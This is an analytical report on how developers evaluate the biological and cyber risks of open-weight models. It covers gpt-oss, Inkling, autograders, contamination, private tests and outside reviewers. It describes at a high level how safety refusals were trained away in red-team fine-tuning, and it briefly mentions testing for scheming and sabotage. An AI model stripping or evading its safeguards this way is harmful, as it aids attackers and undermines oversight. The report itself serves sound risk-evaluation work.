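An autograder that is too strict makes a model look safer than it is. It might reject a correct answer because the wording differs from the rubric or the model used a method that the rubric's author did not think of. An autograder that is too lenient rewards fluent answers that would fail in a laboratory. Readers can judge the likely size of such errors from the agreement rate, which is the share of answers that the autograder and a human expert mark the same way.

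In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 200 questions and sets the danger threshold at 45%. The autograder passes 80 answers, so the developer reports a score of 40% and concludes that the model is below the threshold. If the autograder agrees with an expert on 90% of answers, the two disagree on 20. If all 20 were good answers that the autograder wrongly rejected, the expert would have passed 100, and the true score would be 50%. The table shows the range of possible true scores for three agreement rates.

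| Invented example: agreement rate | Answers in dispute | Score the expert might have given |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 38% to 42% |
| 90% | 20 | 30% to 50% |
| 80% | 40 | 20% to 60% |

The developer's conclusion is safe if the agreement rate is 98%, but at 90% it depends on which way the autograder tends to err. A reader who doesn't know the rate can't tell which case applies.

A single percentage for how often an autograder agrees with an expert can mislead. If the expert would pass only 20% of the answers, an autograder that failed every answer would agree with the expert 80% of the time. A report is more useful if it states separately how often the autograder passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones. The number of answers checked also matters, because agreement on 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

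OpenAI used the expert's comments to improve its long-form autograder, so the fairest check would be how often the expert and the autograder agree on answers that were not used to make those improvements. OpenAI does not mention such a check. It also describes the input of only one expert. Two specialists may well disagree about whether a plan is accurate, in which case an autograder that matches one of them perfectly will sometimes be wrong according to the other.

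Even if a strict autograder lowers every model's score, comparisons between models remain fair as long as it is equally strict with all of them. This is a reasonable defence of the marginal-risk claim, but it doesn't help much with comparisons to human experts. People tend to write shorter answers than language models do, and an autograder may mark them differently. OpenAI does not state whether the same autograders marked its experts' answers.

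The missing agreement rates matter most for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the models fell short. Wallace and colleagues name GPT-4o as the grader for ProtocolQA but do not report checking its marks against a human's, and they do not say who or what marked TroubleshootingBench. The graders may have been excellent, but OpenAI could have published the agreement rates without revealing any questions, and it gives no reason for leaving them out.

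### Secrecy against contamination and secrecy about hazards

Contamination can happen during a test as well as in training, because a model with a web browser may look up the answers. When OpenAI let models browse during ProtocolQA and the virology test, it blocked certain websites, ran a program to flag signs of cheating, and had people review every flagged case. These precautions don't prevent a model from using answers it saw in training.

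Contamination affects the threshold claim and the marginal-risk claim differently. A model that has memorised some answers looks more dangerous than it is, so if it still scores below the threshold, the threshold claim holds. But contamination can make the added risk of a release look too small. In another invented example, a new model can work out 35% of a test's questions, while an older rival can work out only 25% but has memorised the answers to a further 10%. Both score 35%, so the developer reports that the release adds no risk.

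OpenAI's results are consistent with such an effect but don't establish it. On ProtocolQA, whose original questions are public, Wallace and colleagues found fine-tuned gpt-oss only slightly better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528. On TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures were not available online, gpt-oss beat its open rivals by a statistically significant margin, both before and after fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that the rivals' training data included some of the ProtocolQA material. But gpt-oss also had a web browser, which the rivals did not, and it may have more knowledge of practical laboratory work. When the researchers tested the released gpt-oss without the browser, some other open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. Still, the claim that gpt-oss added little is weakest on TroubleshootingBench, where contamination was least likely.

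A drawback of private questions is that outsiders can't tell whether a test is fair. Amazon's launch of its open-weight model Ergo is an example, although the tests concern software, not biology. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares eight open-weight models on three private benchmarks and nine public ones. Ergo came first on all three private benchmarks, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on eight of the nine public ones.

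Amazon keeps the private tasks out of training and believes this makes them the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform. The rivals may have learned the public tests in training, in which case the private ones show their true ability. But the private tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so they may favor a model that Amazon built for similar work. Nobody outside the company can decide between these explanations without seeing the tasks.

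Keeping tests secret to prevent harm serves a different purpose and suits different tests. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their biology tests as harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The long-form threat questions were the only ones the released gpt-oss often refused, and their rubrics would be the most worrying to publish. OpenAI keeps these questions private without citing danger or any other reason.

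OpenAI could publish TroubleshootingBench once it retires the test, or release a handful of sample questions now and stop using them. The long-form rubrics would probably remain dangerous to publish, but OpenAI could still report facts that don't reveal their content, such as the number of questions, the number of experts and the agreement rate.

### Releases with few or no biological scores

Readers can see the inconsistencies in OpenAI's account only because the company published so much. Many developers of open-weight models have published less. Wallace and colleagues say that Google's 2024 report on its Gemma models and Meta's report on Llama 3 estimate possible harm by how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. That description is incomplete for Llama 3, since Meta also ran its two uplift trials. A refusal rate is a poor measure of what an open-weight model could do after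 someone has trained it not to refuse. Thinking Machines did test Inkling's capabilities before releasing it, but it summarised the results without giving scores.

The leading releases of late 2026 reported many scores, mostly for how useful the models are. Amazon launched Ergo on 1 December 2026 with a table of 156 scores for 13 models on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover coding, science and machine learning, and professional work. None tests whether the model could help with a chemical or biological attack. Amazon may still have run such tests, since a company may publish its safety results separately, for instance in a model card. But the launch table lets readers compare Ergo with the 12 other models on customer-service and programming tasks, not on biology.

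Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company will identify and assess severe risks from its most capable models. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), from Amazon's responsible-AI team, applied the framework to an earlier model, Nova 2.0 Lite. Their report covers three areas of severe risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations. Amazon had previously published a similar report on another model, Nova Premier. Such a report on Ergo would let outsiders compare its results with those of Amazon's earlier models, but they could judge the results only if Amazon also disclosed the baselines and the grading.

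Moonshot was more open about cyber risk when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, presents the model as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report, and that it mostly lists improved benchmark scores. He singles out as unusual a section that frankly describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and then reduced it before releasing the weights.

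That account is useful evidence about cyberattacks, but it can't replace chemical or biological tests. Training a model to be worse at writing exploits doesn't necessarily change how well it answers virology questions.

Moonshot also published its results before releasing the weights. It first made the model available through its own apps and programming interface, and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier notes that until then, nobody outside the company could verify the results. Once the weights are out, outsiders can rerun any public benchmark, but the weights alone are not enough to rerun a biological test with private questions.

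## Adversarially fine-tuned models that were never released

Tse and colleagues point out that anyone can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so tests of the released version give only a lower bound on the worst case. They argue that developers should consider adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary before release.

In 2025, OpenAI trained more dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, and published their test scores but did not release the versions. Thinking Machines did something similar with Inkling in 2026, but published only its conclusion.

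### How OpenAI built the dangerous versions

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss two kinds of extra training. Anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science questions. In capability training, they then tried to make the model better at biology or at breaking into computers.

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material and trained it to search the web, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which players recover hidden text from a practice system.

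Capability training takes more expertise than removing refusals, but Wallace and colleagues point out that it need not be malicious. A company that trains a model to be better at ordinary biology or security work may also make it better at harmful work.

The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a large compute budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars), but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $1 million would buy about a quarter of that time, and $5 million would buy more than all of it. An attacker near the top of the seven-figure range would therefore be limited more by expertise and data than by money.

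Few developers describe their attacker in this much detail. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) writes that developers routinely leave such assumptions implicit or specify them inconsistently. Zhang proposes stating six attributes before testing, including technical skill, money, organisation and time. Wallace and colleagues specify the attacker's skill and money, but not the size of the attacker's organisation or how much time it has.

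OpenAI's threat model also leaves out actors with more resources. METR (2025), a non-profit that reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases its own weights for others to use. The start-up itself might intend no harm.

OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns novices, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the training data. But a skilled team could pass the fine-tuned model on to novices, so it makes sense to test a version that no novice could build.

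### What the tests found

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with OpenAI's o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a model that scored below o3 should also be below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse.

In biology, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on every OpenAI test except the tacit-knowledge questions, where it scored one point higher. SecureBio helped run four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues summarise these results as "below o3", which fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's.

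Either result is compatible with OpenAI's verdict that the model was below High. A model below High could still exceed o3, but by no more than the gap between o3 and the High threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to that threshold.

Among the open-weight models, fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

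Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model finished 3 points behind o3. OpenAI also ran five longer exercises that required a complete attack on a simulated network, and no model completed any of them without hints.

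The researchers have a plausible explanation. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the fine-tuned version did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early on promising approaches.

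A patient attacker could solve more challenges with the model by retrying. OpenAI's main measure was whether the model solved a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker working in private might manage that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

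The fine-tuned models may also have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons, including small training sets and simple tools. Another is that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology documents out of the original training data and roughly halved the material from several other biology datasets.

To test whether halving the hazardous training data had mattered, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the halving, and compared it with the open-weight model. The two did about equally well in biology, so the halving seems to have given little protection, and an attacker would probably gain little by reversing it. But the researchers did not try putting the hazardous documents back, and they acknowledge that this might raise the scores further.

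Wallace and colleagues later changed how they described what their results meant, although they reported the results themselves in the same words. In the abstract that OpenAI published in August 2025, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited". The later claim needs more support, because a test can reasonably count in favour of a release without establishing that the harm will be limited.

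### What OpenAI kept back

| Withheld | What OpenAI published about it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the fine-tuned models | Test scores | None stated separately, but the decision appears under the heading "Responsible disclosure" |
| Detailed training procedure | The general approach | It could show attackers how to do the same |
| Internal training data | Short descriptions | None |
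| Estimates of what the training would cost an attacker | The assumed attacker's budget | OpenAI left them for later work |

Under "Responsible disclosure", Wallace and colleagues ask whether publishing their procedure could help adversaries. They answer that the benefits of transparency outweigh this concern because they share only high-level details. This mainly defends what they published. It implies that the omitted details could be dangerous, but they don't discuss those details individually.

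Withholding the fine-tuned weights is easy to justify, because an attacker who downloaded them would get the result of the training without paying for it.

The reasons for withholding the internal data are less clear. Some of the biological data may be hazardous. The browsing data came from training Deep Research, an OpenAI product, so commercial secrecy seems a more likely reason for withholding it. The researchers give no reason for withholding either, so both belong in the unexplained category.

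A smaller obstacle for readers is that the study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI's model card covers the released one. The two documents disagree, for example, on whether any model completed a simulated network attack when given hints. Zhang cites the study as showing gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3 on tacit knowledge, but the study's text puts the fine-tuned model one point above o3. Zhang may have been reading the result for a different version. Differences this small would not change OpenAI's verdict, but readers can't tell how much of them comes from the change of version.

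### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI ran its own biology tests on the three open-weight rivals without fine-tuning them or giving them a browser, though it used specially written prompts to get around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the rivals' capabilities, but say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model. They also expect most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, and infer that any rival that still outscores it is more capable.

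This reply is convincing. Suppose that fine-tuning and a browser together add 10 points to any model's score. If gpt-oss scores 50 with both and a rival scores 35 with neither, gpt-oss appears to lead by 15 points. The rival would score 45 with both, so the true lead is 5. The comparison exaggerates what gpt-oss adds, which makes it a cautious basis for arguing that gpt-oss adds little. It would understate the lead only if fine-tuning and a browser lowered the rival's score.

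The researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web search, to estimate how much a browser might help a rival.

OpenAI's other comparison, between the open rivals and the released gpt-oss without its browser, is less cautious. It makes the test conditions more equal, but OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser, and an attacker who downloads the model gets that skill. If gpt-oss gains more from browsing than its rivals do, testing it without a browser understates what the release adds.

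Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of running and fine-tuning could affect marginal risk, but they do not measure it. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a rival model with the same scores needs a cluster, gpt-oss-120b gives more people access to the same capabilities.

The comparison models also changed during the study. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI relied on these newer models when it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If it had finished the study before they came out,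 gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps can add up. Suppose a model that scored 60 on some test would be dangerous, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Each new release scores 3 points more than the last, and the test has a margin of error of 5 points. Every developer can truthfully report no significant advance over the previous model, yet the seventh new release scores 61. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains the same warning.

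### Inkling's missing scores

Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests on them. It reported in a post that these versions gave no new uplift and remained "comparable to existing open-weight models", but included no scores for them there.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" in one sentence about the company's safety tests but gives no scores for them. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), also from Thinking Machines, repeats the sentence without adding scores.

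The Inkling card has a 24-row table of results comparing the model with eight named rivals. Three rows cover safety, and they measure how the released model responds to harmful and harmless requests. For instance, Inkling scored 98.6% on a test of resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals. But Thinking Machines removed these refusals in its fine-tuning study, and the company writes in its post that they can't serve as a durable safeguard for open weights. It published no scores for the model without refusals, which is the version an attacker would have after removing them.

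Thinking Machines also describes a narrower study than OpenAI's. It trained its models to stop refusing, but does not mention any training to improve their skill in biology or hacking. This may not have made much difference, since most of the gain in OpenAI's biology tests came from removing refusals and adding a browser. But Thinking Machines does not say whether the altered versions of Inkling had a browser.

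"Comparable" is also hard to interpret without numbers. It could describe a model 1 point ahead of its rivals or 10. The company also does not say whether it removed the rivals' refusals.

The model card's general scores give its conclusion some indirect support. On a test of working at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%, so an attacker who wanted a hacking assistant probably already had a better one available. The inference is weaker for biology. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents in the training data. If so, a model with weaker general skills could still contain more of that knowledge.

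The company gives no reason for leaving out the scores measured after fine-tuning. It seems unlikely that it considered them too dangerous to publish, since OpenAI published the same kind of scores for gpt-oss a year earlier.

The warning about small steps applies more strongly to Inkling than to gpt-oss. OpenAI also judged gpt-oss against a fixed threshold, but Thinking Machines named no capability level at which it would have withheld Inkling's weights. It says it plans to publish "stop conditions" in a later framework.

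### What an outsider could repeat

An outsider with the gpt-oss weights and enough computing power could roughly repeat the study. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) provides a public tool for measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. Some of OpenAI's biology training data is public, and so are its capture-the-flag challenges.

The weights of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking are public, so an outsider with the resources could also fine-tune all of them in the same way as gpt-oss, which OpenAI did not do. The experiment would directly measure the bias in OpenAI's comparison without requiring any of the withheld material.

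Outsiders could not rebuild the exact models OpenAI tested, because they would need its internal data, its training software and the near-final version of gpt-oss. They also could not score a new model on OpenAI's private biology questions or compare it with the version of o3 that does not refuse.

For this reason, a repeat study could more easily show that OpenAI's estimate was too low than confirm it. If outsiders built a version of gpt-oss that clearly beat OpenAI's on the public tests, they would show that OpenAI's fine-tuning had not brought out everything the model could do. A weaker version would not confirm the estimate, because the outsiders might just have had poorer data or less skill at training.

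Inkling is harder to work with than gpt-oss-120b. It has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many, and even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. Outsiders can rent access through Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, where the company can monitor what they do. They could measure what Inkling does without its refusals, but Thinking Machines has not published a score to compare with their result.

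## Outside reviewers bound by confidentiality

A developer that does not want to publish its evidence can show some of it to a few outsiders who agree to keep it private. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. How much everyone else can learn from such reviews depends on how much the outsiders saw and how freely they could talk about it.

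In a methodology review, outsiders read how a developer tested its model and suggest improvements, such as a stronger baseline or an additional test. They don't rerun the tests, so they have to take the scores on trust. In an outside test, another organisation puts its own questions or tasks to the model, so at least some of the scores come from someone other than the developer. In a full audit, outsiders examine the internal records behind a safety claim, such as raw results and thresholds, and decide for themselves whether the claim holds.

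MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses an example of deeper access, an audit of Google DeepMind by the auditing organisation AVERI. The auditors worked through a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where outsiders can analyse sensitive material without taking it away. AVERI took no payment for the audit, though it accepts free use of models from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind. OpenAI's gpt-oss study had a methodology review and some outside tests, and Thinking Machines' Inkling had outside tests, but the two companies report nothing comparable to the AVERI audit for their open-weight models.

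### What the reviewers of gpt-oss saw

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to review its fine-tuning study. According to METR, OpenAI initially gave them:

- an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues
- a detailed description of the data and tasks used for the fine-tuning
- transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models

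The reviewers could then question the researchers, in what OpenAI describes as a one-hour session.

OpenAI later published the finished paper, but not the detailed data description or the transcripts. The transcripts let the reviewers see why a model had failed a task, so they could judge the quality of the testing much better than readers of the paper can.

But the transcripts came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried its method. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' advice. To check what OpenAI had done with its recommendations, METR relied on OpenAI's explanations and the published paper. It does not mention seeing transcripts or unpublished scores from gpt-oss itself. So METR can vouch for much of the method, but not for the scores behind OpenAI's verdict.

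OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This excluded most human trials. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, gave participants eight weeks. A reviewer who thought only such a trial could settle the question could not recommend one under these rules.

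OpenAI's model card describes the three reviewers as engaged to "independently review and validate" its methodology. A hurried reader could take this as an endorsement of the release, but METR says it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights.

### How much of the advice OpenAI took

| | OpenAI's count, for all three reviewers | METR's count, for its own advice |
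|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 |
| Acted on | 11 | 8 |
| Marked urgent | 12 | 6 |
| Urgent and acted on | 9 | 5, plus one partly |

METR also cites OpenAI as having adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The extra one is probably METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed and leaves out of its total.

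The two counts of urgent items are also slightly inconsistent. METR made 11 recommendations that it did not mark as urgent, but OpenAI's figures imply only 10 non-urgent recommendations from all three reviewers combined. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, or another reviewer may have considered something urgent that METR did not. Outsiders can't tell why the counts differ, because OpenAI's list of adopted recommendations doesn't show who made each one.

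None of this changes the verdict on gpt-oss. The counts are also a poor measure of how much the review improved the study, because each recommendation counts as one regardless of how much work it required. One of METR's urgent requests was for a clearer description of the assumed attacker, which OpenAI could meet by adding text to its paper. Another was for training data closer to ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory troubleshooting, and OpenAI had to build a new dataset to meet it.

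Some of the advice clearly affected the evidence. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and reran every model. It also added a private test, TroubleshootingBench, and the models' shortfall on it became an important part of the case for release.

OpenAI lists three urgent recommendations that it declined and gives its reasons. One was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds. Another was to use best-of-N sampling (taking the best of several attempts by a model) on every test. OpenAI replied that it had already run some experiments of this kind and expected little further gain.

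One reviewer raised a question about marginal risk. An attacker could use a strong closed model for everything it is willing to answer, and turn to the open model only for the rest. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to measure how well this combination performs. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, because most of the tests are harmless stand-ins, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

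This is a fair objection to running the experiment on those tests. It also means the tests can't show how much an open model helps with requests that closed models refuse, which may be where it adds the most.

METR made six urgent recommendations and reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all of them, so the three recommendations that OpenAI declined probably came from SecureBio or Kang. Neither appears to have published an account of the review. Readers therefore know OpenAI's reasons for declining, but not whether the reviewers who made those recommendations found the reasons convincing.

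### The passage METR removed

METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. It published the account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. METR says that it did not change its conclusions because of the approval process, but that it did make one material edit at OpenAI's request.

The deleted text compared the published paper with the earlier draft. METR had mentioned the differences while discussing how OpenAI responded to its request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI asked for the removal because it treats the contents of drafts as confidential.

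This is a redaction in the strict sense, because METR tells readers that something is missing, roughly what it was about, and who wanted it removed and why. OpenAI may well have had an ordinary reason for the request, since few organisations want outsiders to quote their unfinished drafts. But the deleted text concerned the question readers most need help with. The draft could have described the criteria more definitely than the published paper, less definitely, or differently, and nobody outside the agreement can find out which.

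A right of approval also makes a favourable review weaker evidence, even if every published word is true. Suppose developers commission 100 reviews, of which 60 are favourable and 40 critical. They approve all the favourable ones but block half of the critical ones. The public then sees 80 reviews, of which 75% are favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews commissioned.

There is some evidence that OpenAI used its power sparingly in this case, since METR's published account still contains a direct and unresolved criticism of the company's thresholds. It also helps that METR disclosed the edit, because if a reviewer could not mention a deletion, readers would have no reason to suspect one.

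### OpenAI's unpublished thresholds

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High capability, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI at first answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. METR says that OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them, but does not say why.

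Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. Scientists usually file such a plan with a public registry, where others can check its date and contents. OpenAI's thresholds may be sound, but outsiders who can't see the pre-registration can't tell whether the thresholds were changed after the results came in.

The two answers are compatible if the thresholds are only one input to a broader judgment, as OpenAI's policy says they are. In that case, a reader who knew the thresholds might still predict the verdict wrongly.

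Whether fine-tuned gpt-oss counts as High on OpenAI's published results depends heavily on the rule used. The model beat at least one human baseline on three of the five biology tests, but not on the two troubleshooting tests. The rules in this table are invented, but each is a plausible way to define High.

| Invented rule: a model is High if it beats | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| a human baseline on any test | High |
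| the lowest published human baseline on most of the tests | High |
| the published expert baselines on both troubleshooting tests | Not High |
| a human baseline on every test | Not High |

OpenAI calls the 36.4% baseline on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold" and says it kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. Both statements suggest that it uses one of the stricter rules, under which gpt-oss is not High. But OpenAI may require a test without requiring a model to pass it to count as High, and it does not say how it weighs the five results against each other.

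METR says it paid so much attention to ProtocolQA because this was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If OpenAI had dropped the test, as one reviewer proposed, o3 would have beaten the baseline on every remaining test. A single rule change might therefore have altered the status of a model that OpenAI had already released and that it used as the yardstick for gpt-oss.

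METR was asked only whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were clear, not whether they were good. It would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Because new tests keep being developed, it suggests as a compromise that developers share their current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any tests.

Without a published threshold, well-informed readers can accept all of OpenAI's scores and still doubt its verdict. For example, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at about 25%. He was reasonably happy with the tests and thought they gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models, but he did not think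 they ruled out High capability.

Greenblatt's estimate for o3 was 35%. If OpenAI misjudged o3, comparing gpt-oss with it can't show that gpt-oss is below High. Assuming gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too, Greenblatt's figures imply that if OpenAI was wrong about o3, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss as well (25 divided by 35 is about 71%).

These are one person's rough guesses, and some people who discussed them disagreed. One commenter thought that gpt-oss had been trained to do well on benchmarks, was much weaker in practice and posed almost no risk. Another, with laboratory experience, argued that written tests don't measure the manual skills such work depends on. Publishing the thresholds would separate disagreement about what gpt-oss can do from disagreement about where the thresholds should be, though it would not resolve the commenters' objections.

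Greenblatt approved of OpenAI's choice of reviewers, but noted that nobody knew what the reviewers thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation. METR's account doesn't include this information, because the interpretation was outside METR's remit.

### SecureBio's own tests of gpt-oss

SecureBio did more than review the method. It also tested the model, including the fine-tuned version, so some of the biological evidence does not come from OpenAI alone. Wallace and colleagues published a chart of results from four of its automated benchmarks:

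- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens chosen by experts.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test is about troubleshooting experiments. Because gpt-oss can't read images, the researchers used only the 101 questions that don't need them.
- World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions that only a small number of specialists could be expected to answer.

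The fine-tuned model's lead of roughly 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1-0528 would mean little on any one of these tests. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points on a test with 101 questions and about 12 points on one with 70. An average over four tests is more precise, but still not enough to establish a small difference with much confidence.

SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so it did not test them. The outside tests therefore show only that gpt-oss was somewhat ahead of DeepSeek's model. The claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models depends on OpenAI's own comparisons with the two newer models.

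SecureBio also tested the model on biological design and agentic tasks, and had people probe it by hand (red-teaming). OpenAI summarizes these tests briefly, without separate scores. According to the summary, the fine-tuned model was generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 "in overall reliability and depth".

On the four benchmarks with published results, gpt-oss was about level with o3. If both descriptions are right, gpt-oss must have fallen behind mainly on the tasks without published results. Those tasks most resemble real work, so they could be better evidence than the benchmarks. A reader can't tell how many tasks there were, how far behind gpt-oss was, or whether a patient attacker could get around its failures.

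OpenAI gives no reason for keeping the tasks themselves private. Danger would be a believable one, but it would less easily explain why OpenAI left out the number of tasks and the overall scores.

### Inkling's four testers

Thinking Machines gave early access to four organisations, each with a different subject. Only one of the four subjects concerns chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| Tester | What it looked for |
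|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber work |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Thinking Machines reports the results of all four testers in one sentence. It says they either found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The company does not say which finding applies to which tester.

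The difference matters because a finding about safeguards is little evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights. Thinking Machines describes FAR.AI's task as drawing out dangerous capabilities, which suggests a more useful test. But it doesn't say whether FAR.AI had a version of the model without refusals, how long FAR.AI had access, or which rival models it used for comparison.

The Thinking Machines model cards for Inkling and Inkling-Small both mention "external testing" without naming the testers. In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the Inkling card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

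None of the four testers appears to have published a report on Inkling. The absence is most noticeable for Apollo Research, which keeps a public list of models it has assessed. The list, *Scheming research*, gives what Apollo tested and its main finding for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but as of September 2026 it had no entry for Inkling. It even includes Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo states that it declined to give a formal assessment, so readers at least know not to count Apollo's involvement with that model as reassurance.

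There may be an innocent explanation. Apollo groups its entries under system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and Inkling's card reported no findings from Apollo. The testers may also have signed agreements that prevent them from publishing, but Thinking Machines mentions no such terms and gives no reason for leaving the results out. The public currently has only the names of the four testers, the subjects they covered and the company's own summary.

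### A fuller report on a closed model

SecureBio has since published much more about its work for developers. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a closed OpenAI model, but it shows what an outside tester can disclose while protecting sensitive material.

| Outside check | Access dates | Model versions | Results | Who wrote the public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology review of gpt-oss | Not stated | Transcripts from fine-tuned o4-mini | Recommendations, no scores | OpenAI, and METR with OpenAI's approval |
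| SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss | Not stated | Before and after fine-tuning | Chart for four benchmarks, summary of the rest | OpenAI |
| Four testers of Inkling | Not stated | Not stated | One joint conclusion | Thinking Machines |
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | From 26 October 2026 | Full safeguards, filters off, and no biological safeguards | Scores in a full technical report | SecureBio |

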